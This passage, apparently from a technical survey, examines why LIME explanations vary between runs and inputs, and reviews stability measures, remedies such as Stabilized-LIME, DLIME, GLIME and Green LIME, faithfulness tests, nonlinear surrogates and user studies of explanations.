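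The spread in KL-LIME comes from differences between draws of the network's parameters, unlike the intervals in BayesLIME and EAGLE. An ordinary classifier with fixed parameters gives only one draw and therefore no spread. The spread doesn't include sampling error, because every draw uses the same perturbed samples, or misfit, which explanatory power measures separately. Using fresh samples for each draw would add sampling error, but the user could then no longer tell how much of the spread came from the network. KL-LIME uses the lasso penalty and the explanatory-power curve to choose between shorter and longer explanations by how much information each one loses, without giving any set of features a posterior probability.

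## Why repeated runs disagree, and the remedies

If two LIME explanations of the same black box and the same input disagree, the disagreement comes from the random samples, and drawing more of them will usually reduce it. If the inputs differ slightly, some of the disagreement may come from a real difference in how the black box behaves around them, or from their values falling on opposite sides of a bin edge. Drawing more samples won't remove either cause.

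### How small noise becomes a different list

Even a deterministic classifier can give noisy coefficients. Suppose LIME draws the four masks of "not bad" with equal probability, halves the proximity weight for each deleted word, and fits the surrogate without a ridge penalty. No additive surrogate can match the classifier on all four texts, so the coefficients depend on how often each text is drawn. With 20 samples, the coefficient of "bad" has a standard deviation of about 0.08 around its limit of 0.133 and is negative in roughly one run in 18. With 5,000 samples, the standard deviation falls to about 0.005. If the surrogate could match the classifier exactly, any sufficiently varied set of masks would give the same coefficients.

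Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, point out two more sources of randomness, namely the values that tabular LIME draws within each bin and, with some algorithms, the division of an image into patches.

Feature selection then turns small numerical differences into different lists of features. In *S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) show this with a linear black box, x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, whose features are independent and normally distributed. A least-squares fit with all three features would recover these coefficients exactly on every run. But when they ran the lasso on 1,000 samples, x₃ entered before x₂ about 20% of the time. With a budget of two features, about a fifth of the explanations would have listed x₁ and x₃, and the rest x₁ and x₂.

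This happens because the lasso adds features one at a time, and the effects of features not yet fully included act as noise. When the second feature is about to enter, the lasso compares how strongly x₂ and x₃ correlate with the part of the output still unexplained. These correlation scores differ by 0.05 on average, but with 1,000 samples the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.057 (if the features are not rescaled on each run). The order should therefore reverse in about 19% of runs, which agrees well with the experiment.

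Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in a more realistic setting. They trained a 500-tree random forest on the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, which has 30 features, and explained its prediction for one test instance 100 times. Each run used 1,000 samples and selected five features with the lasso. Only three features appeared in all 100 lists, and their order varied between runs.

### Measures of stability

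The most common measure of agreement between two lists A and B is the Jaccard similarity from the EAGLE experiments, also called the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It ignores order, so Zhou and colleagues compute it separately for the top feature, the top two, and so on.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two indices that compare every pair among m runs. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs select the same features:

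VSI = average over all pairs of runs of |F_a ∩ F_b| / p

Here F_a and F_b are the sets of features selected in the two runs, and p is the number of features in each. Two five-feature lists with four features in common score 0.80, compared with a Jaccard index of 0.67.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the numbers attached to each feature. For every run that selected feature j, it takes a 95% confidence interval around the coefficient:

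PAR_j = (pairs of runs whose intervals for j overlap) / (all pairs of runs that selected j)

CSI = average of PAR_j over the features

Visani and colleagues multiply both indices by 100. They tested LIME on a credit-scoring model with 20 features, using ten runs and seven features per explanation. The explanations were consistent across runs with one choice of kernel width and ridge penalty but varied widely with another. Computing the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, so checking stability is quick when the black box is fast.

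When each run picks seven features out of 20, chance alone gives an average VSI of 35, because two random lists would share about 2.45 features. The CSI has a more serious weakness. A low CSI is a clear warning, but a high one doesn't mean that the coefficients are precise, because noisy coefficients also have wide intervals. If the intervals are accurate, those from two runs will fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, whatever the number of samples. With 20 samples of "not bad", for example, one run might give "bad" a coefficient of 0.20 and another −0.02. The intervals would be about ±0.16, so the CSI would count these as agreeing even though the signs differ.

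### How much explanations vary

The breast-cancer instance that Zhou and colleagues used for their demonstration was less stable than most. The table gives the average Jaccard index over pairs of 20 LIME runs, each with 1,000 samples:

| Features compared | Forest, one instance | Forest, average of 50 instances | Support-vector machine, one instance | Recurrent network, one patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
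| Top 1 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The support-vector machine, a classifier that here has a smooth curved boundary, used the same breast-cancer data. The recurrent network predicts sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 variables, so LIME has 600 features to choose from.

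These averages can overstate how well the runs agree. For the single forest instance, every run had the same top three features. Two lists of four features that share only three have a Jaccard index of 0.6, so an average of 0.66 implies that only about 15% of the pairs of runs agreed on the fourth. The score of 0.61 for the top feature implies that one feature came first in about 15 of the 20 runs and another in about five.

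The 2016 paper that introduced LIME describes the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise". For random forests with a few dozen features this is defensible, but for other models it is not. Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, ran LIME ten times on one test instance in each of six settings, with the default 5,000 samples. They report the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the Jaccard index:

| Data | Random forest | Neural network |
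|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9% | 58% |
| Liver disease | 18% | 55% |
| Hepatitis | 16% | 39% |

One instance per setting is very little evidence, but the neural network's explanations varied more in all three datasets.

LIME's explanations of images also vary between runs. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, explained the predictions of four image networks on 1,735 photographs, using five random seeds. They compared the heatmaps using SSIM, a measure of image similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. The average similarity between seeds was 0.59 for GoogLeNet and 0.56 for ResNet-50. For versions of these two networks trained to resist small changes to pixels, it was 0.71 and 0.67. The heatmaps also changed when the number of samples rose from 500 to 1,000. Another similarity score, which responds to outlines, stayed high in both tests, probably because the patches keep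 their boundaries when their weights change.

Published accuracy scores can hide instability. Bansal and colleagues scored explanations by restoring pixels in order of importance, as in the earlier test on scanned documents. Averaged over all the photographs, changing the number of patches altered this score 130 times as much as changing the seed. Seed noise largely cancels out in such an average because it is as likely to raise an image's score as to lower it, whereas changing the number of patches may shift many images' scores the same way. The ratio is therefore of little use for judging the explanation a user sees for one image. For ResNet-50, the error in locating the main object averaged 0.30, and its standard deviation across seeds was 0.16 for a typical image.

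### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, carried out an early test of whether similar inputs get similar explanations. If E(x) is the list of weights that explains input x, they look for the largest value of

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

among inputs x′ close to x. A value of 5 means that some nearby input changes the explanation by five times as much as the input itself changed. There is no ideal value, so they use the ratio only to compare methods.

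They searched within 0.1 of each test point, and allowed only 40 evaluations per search for LIME and SHAP because both are slow. For data with categories, where small continuous changes make little sense, they compared each record with its neighbours among about 600 test records. On a simple two-feature problem, LIME's explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring inputs for a two-layer neural network. On 100 images of handwritten digits, tiny changes to the image altered the explanations from every method they tried, LIME's most notably. Adding random noise to one digit hardly changed the network's predicted probability but changed LIME's explanation dramatically.

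These results probably mix input sensitivity with seed noise. If LIME draws new samples for every explanation, E(x) and E(x′) will differ even when x and x′ are nearly identical. A random difference of 0.05 between two explanations, divided by a distance of 0.01 between the inputs, gives a ratio of 5. Taking the largest of 40 such ratios favours the noisiest pairs. Repeating each explanation at the same input, or using the same random masks for both inputs, would show how much of the ratio is due to the input.

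Some sensitivity would remain even with unlimited samples. In the earlier loan example, the bin edge is at age 28, so a 27-year-old and a 29-year-old get explanations based on different bins. In images, slight noise can move the patch boundaries.

LIME can avoid such jumps if it perturbs continuous inputs with normally distributed noise. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the ratio for this version, C-LIME, can't exceed

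(largest gradient of the black box) / (2σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features. If the gradient is never larger than 1 and σ is 0.5, the bound is 1, so moving the input by 0.1 changes the explanation by at most 0.1. With σ at 0.05, the change could be ten times as large. Wider sampling gives a better guarantee but a less local explanation. The bound also applies to the explanation that C-LIME approaches with unlimited samples, so it doesn't limit the difference between two short runs.

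An explanation may not need to be stable when the black box is unstable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give the example of an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, by an amount that varies between images. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see the noisy pixels because they affect the output. Someone who wants to learn about the objects in the images would prefer an explanation that leaves those pixels out. Forcing explanations of similar images to agree would help the person studying the objects but mislead the person debugging the classifier.

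### Fixing the seed or drawing more samples

The simplest way to get the same explanation every time is to fix the random seed, as Sokol and Flach suggest. This needs no extra computation and helps when someone has to reproduce an explanation later, but it only hides the variation. In the breast-cancer example, a fixed seed would always put the same feature first, and the user wouldn't learn that a different one comes first under about a quarter of seeds. Someone could also try several seeds and fix the one whose list looks best. Running LIME with ten seeds and reporting how often each feature appears takes ten times as many queries, but it shows the user which features to rely on.

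Drawing more samples reduces the noise, but slowly, since halving it takes four times as many queries. The number of samples needed depends on the black box, the instance, the kernel width and how close the competing features are.

### Stabilized-LIME: testing each choice of feature

The method of Zhou and colleagues, Stabilized-LIME, finds a suitable number of samples by testing each decision that the lasso makes. The procedure is:

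1. Draw an initial set of samples, such as 1,000, and start the lasso.
2. Whenever a feature is about to enter, take the two best candidates and compute c₁ and c₂, their average products with the unexplained part of the output.
3. Accept the leading candidate if c₁ − c₂ > Z_α × √(2v / n), where n is the number of samples, v is the variance of the difference between the two products for a single sample, and Z_α is 1.645 for a 5% error rate.
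4. Otherwise, increase the number of samples to n × (Z_α / Z_p)², where Z_p is the observed difference divided by √(2v / n), and start again.

The test estimates whether a fresh run would rank the two candidates in the same order. The 2 appears because both the current run and the fresh one contain noise. In the linear example, a gap of 0.05 at 1,000 samples gives a Z_p of about 0.62, so the method would increase the sample to about 7,000. A gap half as large would need about 28,000. If two features are exactly equal, no sample size will reliably pass the test, so the user has to set a maximum.

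Stabilized-LIME improved agreement in nearly every case where there was room for improvement:

| Features compared | Forest, one instance | Forest, average of 50 instances | Support-vector machine, one instance | Recurrent network, one patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
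| Top 5 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Maximum samples | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

These are large gains, but Stabilized-LIME could use 10 to 100 times as many samples as the 1,000 given to ordinary LIME. Ordinary LIME with 10,000 or 100,000 samples might have done about as well. The test is useful mainly because it spends extra queries only on instances that need them, and the comparison doesn't measure this. When queries are slow or cost money, 100,000 for a single explanation will often be too many.

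Stabilized-LIME's test has a similar purpose to BayesLIME's sample-size formula. BayesLIME estimates how many samples are needed to make a coefficient's interval narrow enough, while Stabilized-LIME estimates how many are needed to determine which feature to select next. A user who mainly reads the list of features needs Stabilized-LIME's estimate.

### DLIME: a neighbourhood without randomness

Zafar and Khan's method, DLIME, replaces the random samples with records from the training data. It groups the training records by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. It then finds the training record nearest to the instance and fits a linear model to the black box's predictions for all the records in that record's cluster. None of these steps is random, so the Jaccard distance between runs was zero in all six settings. Any deterministic procedure, including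 a bad one, would get the same score.

DLIME uses real records, so it avoids the impossible combinations that LIME's sampler creates. But it needs the training data, and it has far fewer points to fit. Zafar and Khan divided each dataset into two clusters. The hepatitis data had about 20 features and 80 usable records, 64 of them for training, so a cluster held 32 records on average. A linear model fitted to so few records can be a poor guide to the black box.

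A cluster that contains around half the training data is also hardly local. Unless the fit weights records by their distance from the instance, every patient in a cluster will get the same coefficients. Visani and colleagues add that DLIME may approximate the black box badly where training records are sparse. Zafar and Khan don't report how well their surrogates matched the black box, so we can't tell from their experiment whether DLIME lost fidelity in gaining stability.

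### GLIME and Green LIME: choosing better samples

*GLIME* traces much of LIME's instability to the same tiny weights that let the ridge penalty dominate. The package's default cosine distance avoids such tiny weights. In the paper's example, image explanations from two random seeds had a Jaccard index below 0.4 even with 16,384 samples.

GLIME-Binomial, one of the paper's remedies, builds the weights into the sampling. In LIME with Euclidean distance, each hidden patch multiplies a sample's weight by exp(−1/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. GLIME-Binomial instead hides each patch independently with probability 1 / (1 + exp(1/σ²)) and weights all samples equally. Both procedures approach the same explanation as the number of samples grows, but GLIME-Binomial doesn't waste queries on samples with very little weight. With 20 patches and σ = 1, it would hide about 27% of the patches in each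 sample on average. At the same settings, 1,000 of LIME's usual samples would be equivalent to only about 21 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula for effective sample size.

The gain is less meaningful at the width of 0.25 that the paper criticises. GLIME-Binomial would hide each patch with a probability of about one in nine million, so with 20 patches only about one sample in 440,000 would differ from the original image. Runs would agree because nearly every query would use the same unaltered image, which gives no information about the patches. Changing the sampling distribution therefore doesn't remove the need for a sensible width.

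The *GLIME* paper also proposes sampling from a distribution centred on the instance, such as a normal distribution, instead of replacing patches with a fixed colour. On ImageNet, it found that LIME's samples were typically far from the original image, at a distance of about 0.7 times the image's length as a vector. Samples closer to the image give higher local fidelity, and the explanation no longer depends on the replacement colour. However, the weights then describe the effect of slight changes to a patch, so a user who wants to know what would happen if the patch were missing needs LIME's original samples.

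Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, reduce the randomness further by choosing where to query. They use D-optimal design, which places a limited number of measurements where they determine the coefficients most precisely. With a single feature, the best design has one point on each side of the instance. To get more samples, they add a little random noise to these points, and they always include the instance itself. Since every run queries nearly the same places, the coefficients vary less between runs.

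Their test used a smooth curve with one input. At each of 11 points, they ran both methods 100 times with 10 samples per run and measured the weighted squared error between the surrogate and the curve. Green LIME had a lower average error at 10 of the 11 points. The reductions ranged from almost nothing to 21%, and half of them were below 3%. At the remaining point, at the edge of the data, its average error was 35% higher.

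The idea is promising, but the evidence for it is limited so far. Stadler and colleagues want to save energy by making fewer queries, but their test gave both methods the same number of samples, so it doesn't measure a saving. They also chose the kernel widths with OptiLIME, which has to run LIME many times, and they acknowledge that this would be impractical for a black box that takes a lot of computation to run. The design assumes that the black box is close to linear within the kernel's width. If it isn't, Green LIME will query the same unrepresentative places on every run and make much the same error each time.

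### Stable explanations can be wrong

Visani and colleagues acknowledge that high values of their indices show only that runs agree, and that the explanation may still match the model poorly.

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested LIME on data for which they knew the right answer. They generated records with eight features and divided the records into six regions, using a decision tree on the first three features. In each region, a different set of three features determined the class. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point in each region. LIME mostly selected the three features that divide the regions, even where other features determined the class. When they reduced the spread of the samples to a tenth of the default in one region, LIME selected the correct local features.

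The original explanations were partly right. The dividing features do matter across the wide neighbourhood that LIME sampled by default, because moving a record into another region changes the forest's output. But the explanations would have misled a user who wanted to know what mattered within the record's own region, and repeating the run would have made them look more reliable. Taking more samples would not have helped, since they would have come from the same wide neighbourhood.

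Runs can agree perfectly even when the right answer is in doubt. In one test, Zhou and colleagues explained a known formula that includes the term 10 sin(πx₁x₂). Stabilized-LIME reached a Jaccard index of 1.0 at every position, which shows that its runs agreed on the order of the features but not what that order was. Zhou and colleagues expected x₁ to enter before x₂, but at the test point the formula's rate of change is about 10.9 for x₁ and 11.3 for x₂, which suggests the opposite order.

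### Unstable explanations can reflect near-ties

Instability sometimes reflects a real property of the black box. In the breast-cancer example, Stabilized-LIME's runs agreed on the first four features but not on the fifth, which was either "mean radius" or "worst concave points". The score of 0.85 implies that the 20 runs split about 14 to 6. Zhou and colleagues explain that the two features have very similar local effects, and that raising the maximum number of samples would make the choice more consistent.

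More samples would show which of the two has the slightly larger effect, but they wouldn't make the difference more important. A user who saw the same fifth feature every time might conclude that the other doesn't matter. When the test in Stabilized-LIME reaches its maximum number of samples without a clear result, the software could report that the features are tied and show both. The list would be one feature longer, but it would describe the forest more accurately than a consistent choice between two features that the forest uses almost equally.

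## Tests of faithfulness and of usefulness to people

Repeated runs of LIME can produce the same wrong explanation, so researchers need to test its explanations against something else. They have used simple models they could already read, the black box's outputs on new samples, and people's performance on a task.

### Models with known features

Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on 1,600 book reviews and 1,600 DVD reviews, so that no prediction depended on more than ten words. They treated each model as a black box, had LIME pick ten words per review, and counted how many of the words the model used were among them. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of these words for both kinds of model on both datasets. A method that removes words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

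This is good evidence that LIME finds words that matter, but the test was easy in some respects. If a tree used four words, LIME could select those four and six irrelevant ones and still score 100%. The score also doesn't depend on the weights, so both words in "not bad" would count as recovered even though the additive surrogate can't show that "not" reverses the effect of "bad". A model that uses at most ten words is not much more complicated than the surrogate, so the result may not carry over to a large neural network.

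In another simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random 25% of the words as untrustworthy. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing the marked words from the review changed it. A simulated user saw only the explanation, and mistrusted the prediction if removing the marked words changed the surrogate's output. For every black box they tried, the simulated user identified trustworthy predictions best with LIME's explanations.

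Two of the three rival methods had little chance of doing well in this comparison. They gave no usable weights, so the simulated user mistrusted any prediction whose list contained a marked word, and a random list of ten words contains at least one marked word 94% of the time. The third rival, which used gradients, followed the same rule as LIME, so LIME's lead over it is more informative than its lead over the other two.

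### Submodular pick

To choose the small set of explanations that represents the model as a whole, Ribeiro and colleagues use a procedure called submodular pick. If the user is willing to read B explanations, it works as follows:

1. Explain every instance in a collection, and record the absolute weight Wᵢⱼ of feature j in explanation i.
2. Give each feature the importance Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), so that features with large weights in many explanations count most.
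3. Add the instance whose explanation contains the most importance not yet covered, and repeat until there are B instances.

Suppose LIME has explained three reviews and the user will read two:

| Review | "not" | "bad" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Importance | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A and B each cover 1.4, so the procedure can start with A. B would then add nothing and C would add 0.5, so the procedure picks C next. Choosing the two largest explanations would have shown the user the same two words twice.

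Finding the set of explanations with the best coverage exactly is NP-hard. However, coverage is submodular, meaning that an explanation adds less coverage as the user sees more of the others. The step-by-step procedure is therefore guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

Because submodular pick uses absolute weights, it can hide reversals. Once the user has seen a review with "not bad", where "bad" has a positive weight, a review where "bad" has a negative weight adds nothing to the coverage score for that word. The user could come away thinking that "bad" makes a positive prediction more likely. Submodular pick also needs features that recur across instances, as words do. Image patches do not recur, and the 2016 paper leaves images to future work.

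Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure on pairs of random forests with nearly the same validation accuracy but test accuracies at least five points apart. The data included ten artificial features that were related to the class in the training and validation sets but not in the test set. A simulated user chose the forest that relied less on the artificial features seen in the explanations. Across 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick did best, and its advantage over choosing instances at random was largest when the user saw only a few instances.

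### The 2016 experiments with people

The main experiment used the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version after removing many of the words that would not generalise, and tested both on 1,638 web pages about atheism or Christianity:

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
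| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The classifier with the higher test accuracy was the worse of the two. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations from both classifiers alongside the documents and said which would do better in the real world. Each worker saw six documents, with up to six highlighted words per explanation. The explanations came from LIME or the word-removal method, and the documents were chosen by random or submodular pick. Each combination had 100 workers.

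Workers were good at finding the better classifier with every combination, and best with LIME and submodular pick. But no group saw the documents and predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations added. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data without noticing its problems. That suggests explanations helped, though a different study is a weak substitute for a control group. The word-removal method's success suggests that a rough list of influential words may be enough for this task.

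In the next experiment, crowd workers improved the original classifier by marking words to delete. Ten workers each saw ten explanations of ten words. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier on each worker's choices, then showed each of the ten new classifiers to five new workers, which produced 50 classifiers. Another round produced 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and it rose more when submodular pick chose the documents than when they were chosen at random. The three rounds together took just under 11 minutes of work. This experiment also lacked a comparison with workers who picked from a plain list of the classifier's most influential words overall.

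For the best-known experiment, they deliberately built a bad image classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine-learning course, ten of its predictions. Eight were correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, and answered again:

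| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students noticed the snow only on the second look, which is a large change even for a small sample. Some of them might have noticed it on a second look without explanations, but there was no control group to check this. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because every student saw a bad classifier, so it could reflect either better judgement or general suspicion. Showing half of them a good classifier would have tested whether explanations also preserve trust in a model that deserves it.

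All of these experiments involved faults that a person could recognise at once, such as reliance on a message header or a snowy background. They are much weaker evidence that LIME would help someone notice when a medical model gives slightly too much weight to a legitimate symptom.

### Fidelity, relevance and anchoring

Most later tests of faithfulness measure how closely the surrogate matches the black box across the neighbourhood. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) argue that this can miss what a reader wants to know. They distinguish two errors:

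- **Fidelity error** is the average squared gap between the surrogate and the black box over all samples near the instance.
- **Relevance error** is the average squared gap between the black box's output on a sample and its output on the instance, counting only samples that get the same surrogate score as the instance.

Suppose a bank approves a loan, and the explanation lists the applicant's income and low debt. In the simplest case, relevance error is the share of similar applicants with the same two features whom the bank would refuse. An error of 0.02 means the bank would approve 98% of them. The formal definition is slightly broader because it also includes applicants whose two features differ in ways that cancel out, leaving the surrogate's score unchanged.

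An explanation is anchored if the surrogate's output on the instance equals the black box's. LIME doesn't require this, and the hand-fitted surrogate for "not bad" missed by 0.089. An anchored surrogate outputs the black box's prediction for the instance on every sample with the same score as the instance. If the black box's output on one of those samples differs from that prediction, the difference is also the surrogate's error. Relevance error therefore can't exceed fidelity error divided by the probability of drawing such a sample. For five features and the sampling used in most of the paper's experiments, relevance error is at most 4.79 times fidelity error.

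For "not bad", with the weight halving for each deleted word, the errors are:

| Surrogate | Output for "not bad" (classifier: 0.8) | Fidelity error | Relevance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" alone, fitted as in LIME | 0.567 | 0.073 | 0.163 |
| "not" alone, fitted as in LIME | 0.667 | 0.036 | 0.053 |
| "not" alone, anchored | 0.800 | 0.047 | 0.053 |
| Both words, fitted as in LIME | 0.711 | 0.032 | 0 |

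Anchoring the "not" surrogate raises its fidelity error by a third but leaves its relevance error unchanged, because the same texts keep "not" either way. When the surrogate uses both words, its relevance error is zero because no other text gets the same score, yet the surrogate is still wrong about the review. Relevance error depends on which features the explanation names and on their relative weights, so it doesn't measure whether the weights are the right size.

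Koriche and colleagues compared LIME with two anchored methods on 16 tabular datasets. They explained a neural network's predictions for ten instances from each dataset, using five coefficients and 5,000 samples. In all 160 cases, LIME's output for the instance being explained differed from the network's. Each dataset's average gap was between 0.026 and 0.783, with outputs on a scale from −1 to 1. In seven of the 80 classification cases, the gap was above 1, which is half the distance between the two classes.

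The table compares LIME with the anchored method that searches for an exact optimum, on five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Fidelity error, LIME | Fidelity error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Nomao (matching place records) | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.225 |
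| California housing | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Cancer drug response | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.038 |

LIME had a lower fidelity error than the anchored method on 14 of the 16 datasets, but a higher relevance error on 15 and an equal one on the other. Its relevance error was typically about 1.3 times as large. Results varied a lot between instances, so the gap on any one dataset is uncertain, but the pattern across datasets is convincing. The classifiers in this test returned only a class label, which is harder for a linear surrogate to match than a probability, so LIME's gaps on the instance may be smaller in ordinary use.

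Koriche and colleagues attribute both results to the missing anchor. The evidence is strong for fidelity, where LIME's advantage grew with its gap on the instance (a correlation of 0.92) and disappeared when the gap was small. The missing anchor alone can't explain the relevance result, because shifting the intercept of any LIME explanation would anchor it without changing its relevance error. The improvement in relevance must come from the different features or relative weights that the anchored search finds.

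### Nonlinear surrogates

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu) replaces the straight line with a chain of connected line segments to follow a black box that curves sharply near the instance. The method, HF-LIME, builds these segments from hinge functions such as max(0, age − 30), which is zero up to age 30 and rises steadily afterwards. It can also multiply hinges to represent interactions. Like s-LIME, HF-LIME draws its samples at distances that match the kernel, using a technique from the earlier method LEMON.

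They tested the methods on five datasets, three kinds of black box and six kernel widths, measuring error on 50,000 new samples around each instance. At LIME's default width, the typical errors (root mean squared) for a random forest were:

| Dataset | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| Diabetes | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Breast cancer | 0.367 | 0.065 | 0.040 |
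| Credit | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| Liver disease | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.068 |

Across all settings, HF-LIME's error averaged 64.8% below LIME's. LEMON, which still uses a linear surrogate, had an error 47% below LIME's. Nearly three quarters of HF-LIME's improvement therefore came from better sampling, which doesn't make the explanation harder to read.

The comparison probably also exaggerates LIME's errors. For a neural network on the breast-cancer data, LIME's error was 0.985, while always predicting a probability of 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. LIME's samples follow the spread of the training data, so at large widths many of the test samples may lie far outside the region LIME sampled. LEMON and HF-LIME were trained on samples from the same distribution as the test samples.

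The hinges are harder to read than LIME's weights, because one feature can have several and each applies only on one side of its threshold. Shrestha and colleagues combine them into a single contribution per feature, which restores a short list but discards the bends that made the surrogate more accurate. Simply adding the coefficients could also mislead, since a straight line with slope 1 can be written as max(0, x − t) − max(0, t − x), whose coefficients add up to zero.

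*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses a different nonlinear surrogate. It fits an ordinary decision tree to the perturbed samples, turns the tree into a small neural network, and replaces the yes-or-no splits with gradual ones. It then adjusts all the splits together to match the black box. The black box in the tests was a neural network with four hidden layers, and fidelity was the R² on the perturbed samples:

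| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree beat the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets in the paper, though its explanations of digits were less stable (0.816 against 0.980). On the Ames housing data, the linear surrogate was clearly better. On the California housing data, an ordinary tree, which a reader can follow from top to bottom, achieved most of the gain.

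The paper claims that readers can still trace a path through the neural version, but its gradual splits make this doubtful. At the initial settings, a record that is 0.1 beyond a threshold (with features scaled from 0 to 1) gets a value of about 0.10, where a hard split would give 1, so the record goes partly down both branches. The two papers on nonlinear surrogates measure the gain in fidelity, but neither reports a test of whether people understand the results.

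### Whether explanations improve decisions

User studies since 2016 offer little evidence that LIME improves decisions, and somewhat more that people find it helpful. In the most relevant test, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) gave fraud analysts real transactions in three stages: the data alone, then the data with the model's score, then both with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter.

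The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Adding the model's score lowered their accuracy, and adding explanations recovered only part of the loss. Explanations may therefore help analysts who already see a model's score. The analysts liked LIME least, probably because its explanations varied little from case to case. The stages came in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue may account for some of the differences.

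Other experiments test whether people can predict what the model will do. In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024), participants guessed a classifier's output from a text, with or without an explanation. Accuracy differed by at least 12.9%, apparently in favour of explanations. Average confidence was 3.6 without explanations and 3.0 with LIME. If the gain in accuracy is real, LIME helped people while lowering their confidence, which suggests that it did more than reassure them.

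Other studies had less encouraging results. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), people using LIME detected the model's mistakes more often than people using SHAP. But when participants had to predict the model's behaviour from a set of explained examples, eight of about 24 LIME users answered wrongly and six said they didn't know. In six interviews for *Why model why?* (2020), the three people without machine-learning knowledge struggled to connect the probabilities LIME displayed with the classification.

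People can also overestimate how well they understand LIME's explanations. *LIMEtree* (2020) introduced a method that explains several classes with one small decision tree, and compared it with separate LIME explanations for each class. Participants used both methods, in random order, to answer questions about how an image classifier would behave. They answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree. Yet every participant rated LIME easy or very easy to use, which the paper interprets as overconfidence.

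That result is a reason for caution about studies that rely on ratings. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), participants said LIME helped them understand a prediction in 86 of 200 cases, whereas without an explanation they said they understood it in only seven. These answers don't show whether their understanding was correct. The human evaluation in *GLIME* has the same limitation and only ten participants in each part. Participants rated LIME's explanations of wrong predictions 2.33 on average and GLIME's 3.42.

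*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* cites similar evidence from medicine, a 2024 review of 52 articles which concluded that LIME raised clinicians' confidence in models' decisions. Higher confidence is useful only when the model is right, and it is harmful when the model is wrong.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies as low risk for bias. One of these randomly assigned 118 people to LIME, another heatmap method or counterfactual images, which show how an image would have to change to get a different prediction. The counterfactuals did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and all received some kind of explanation.

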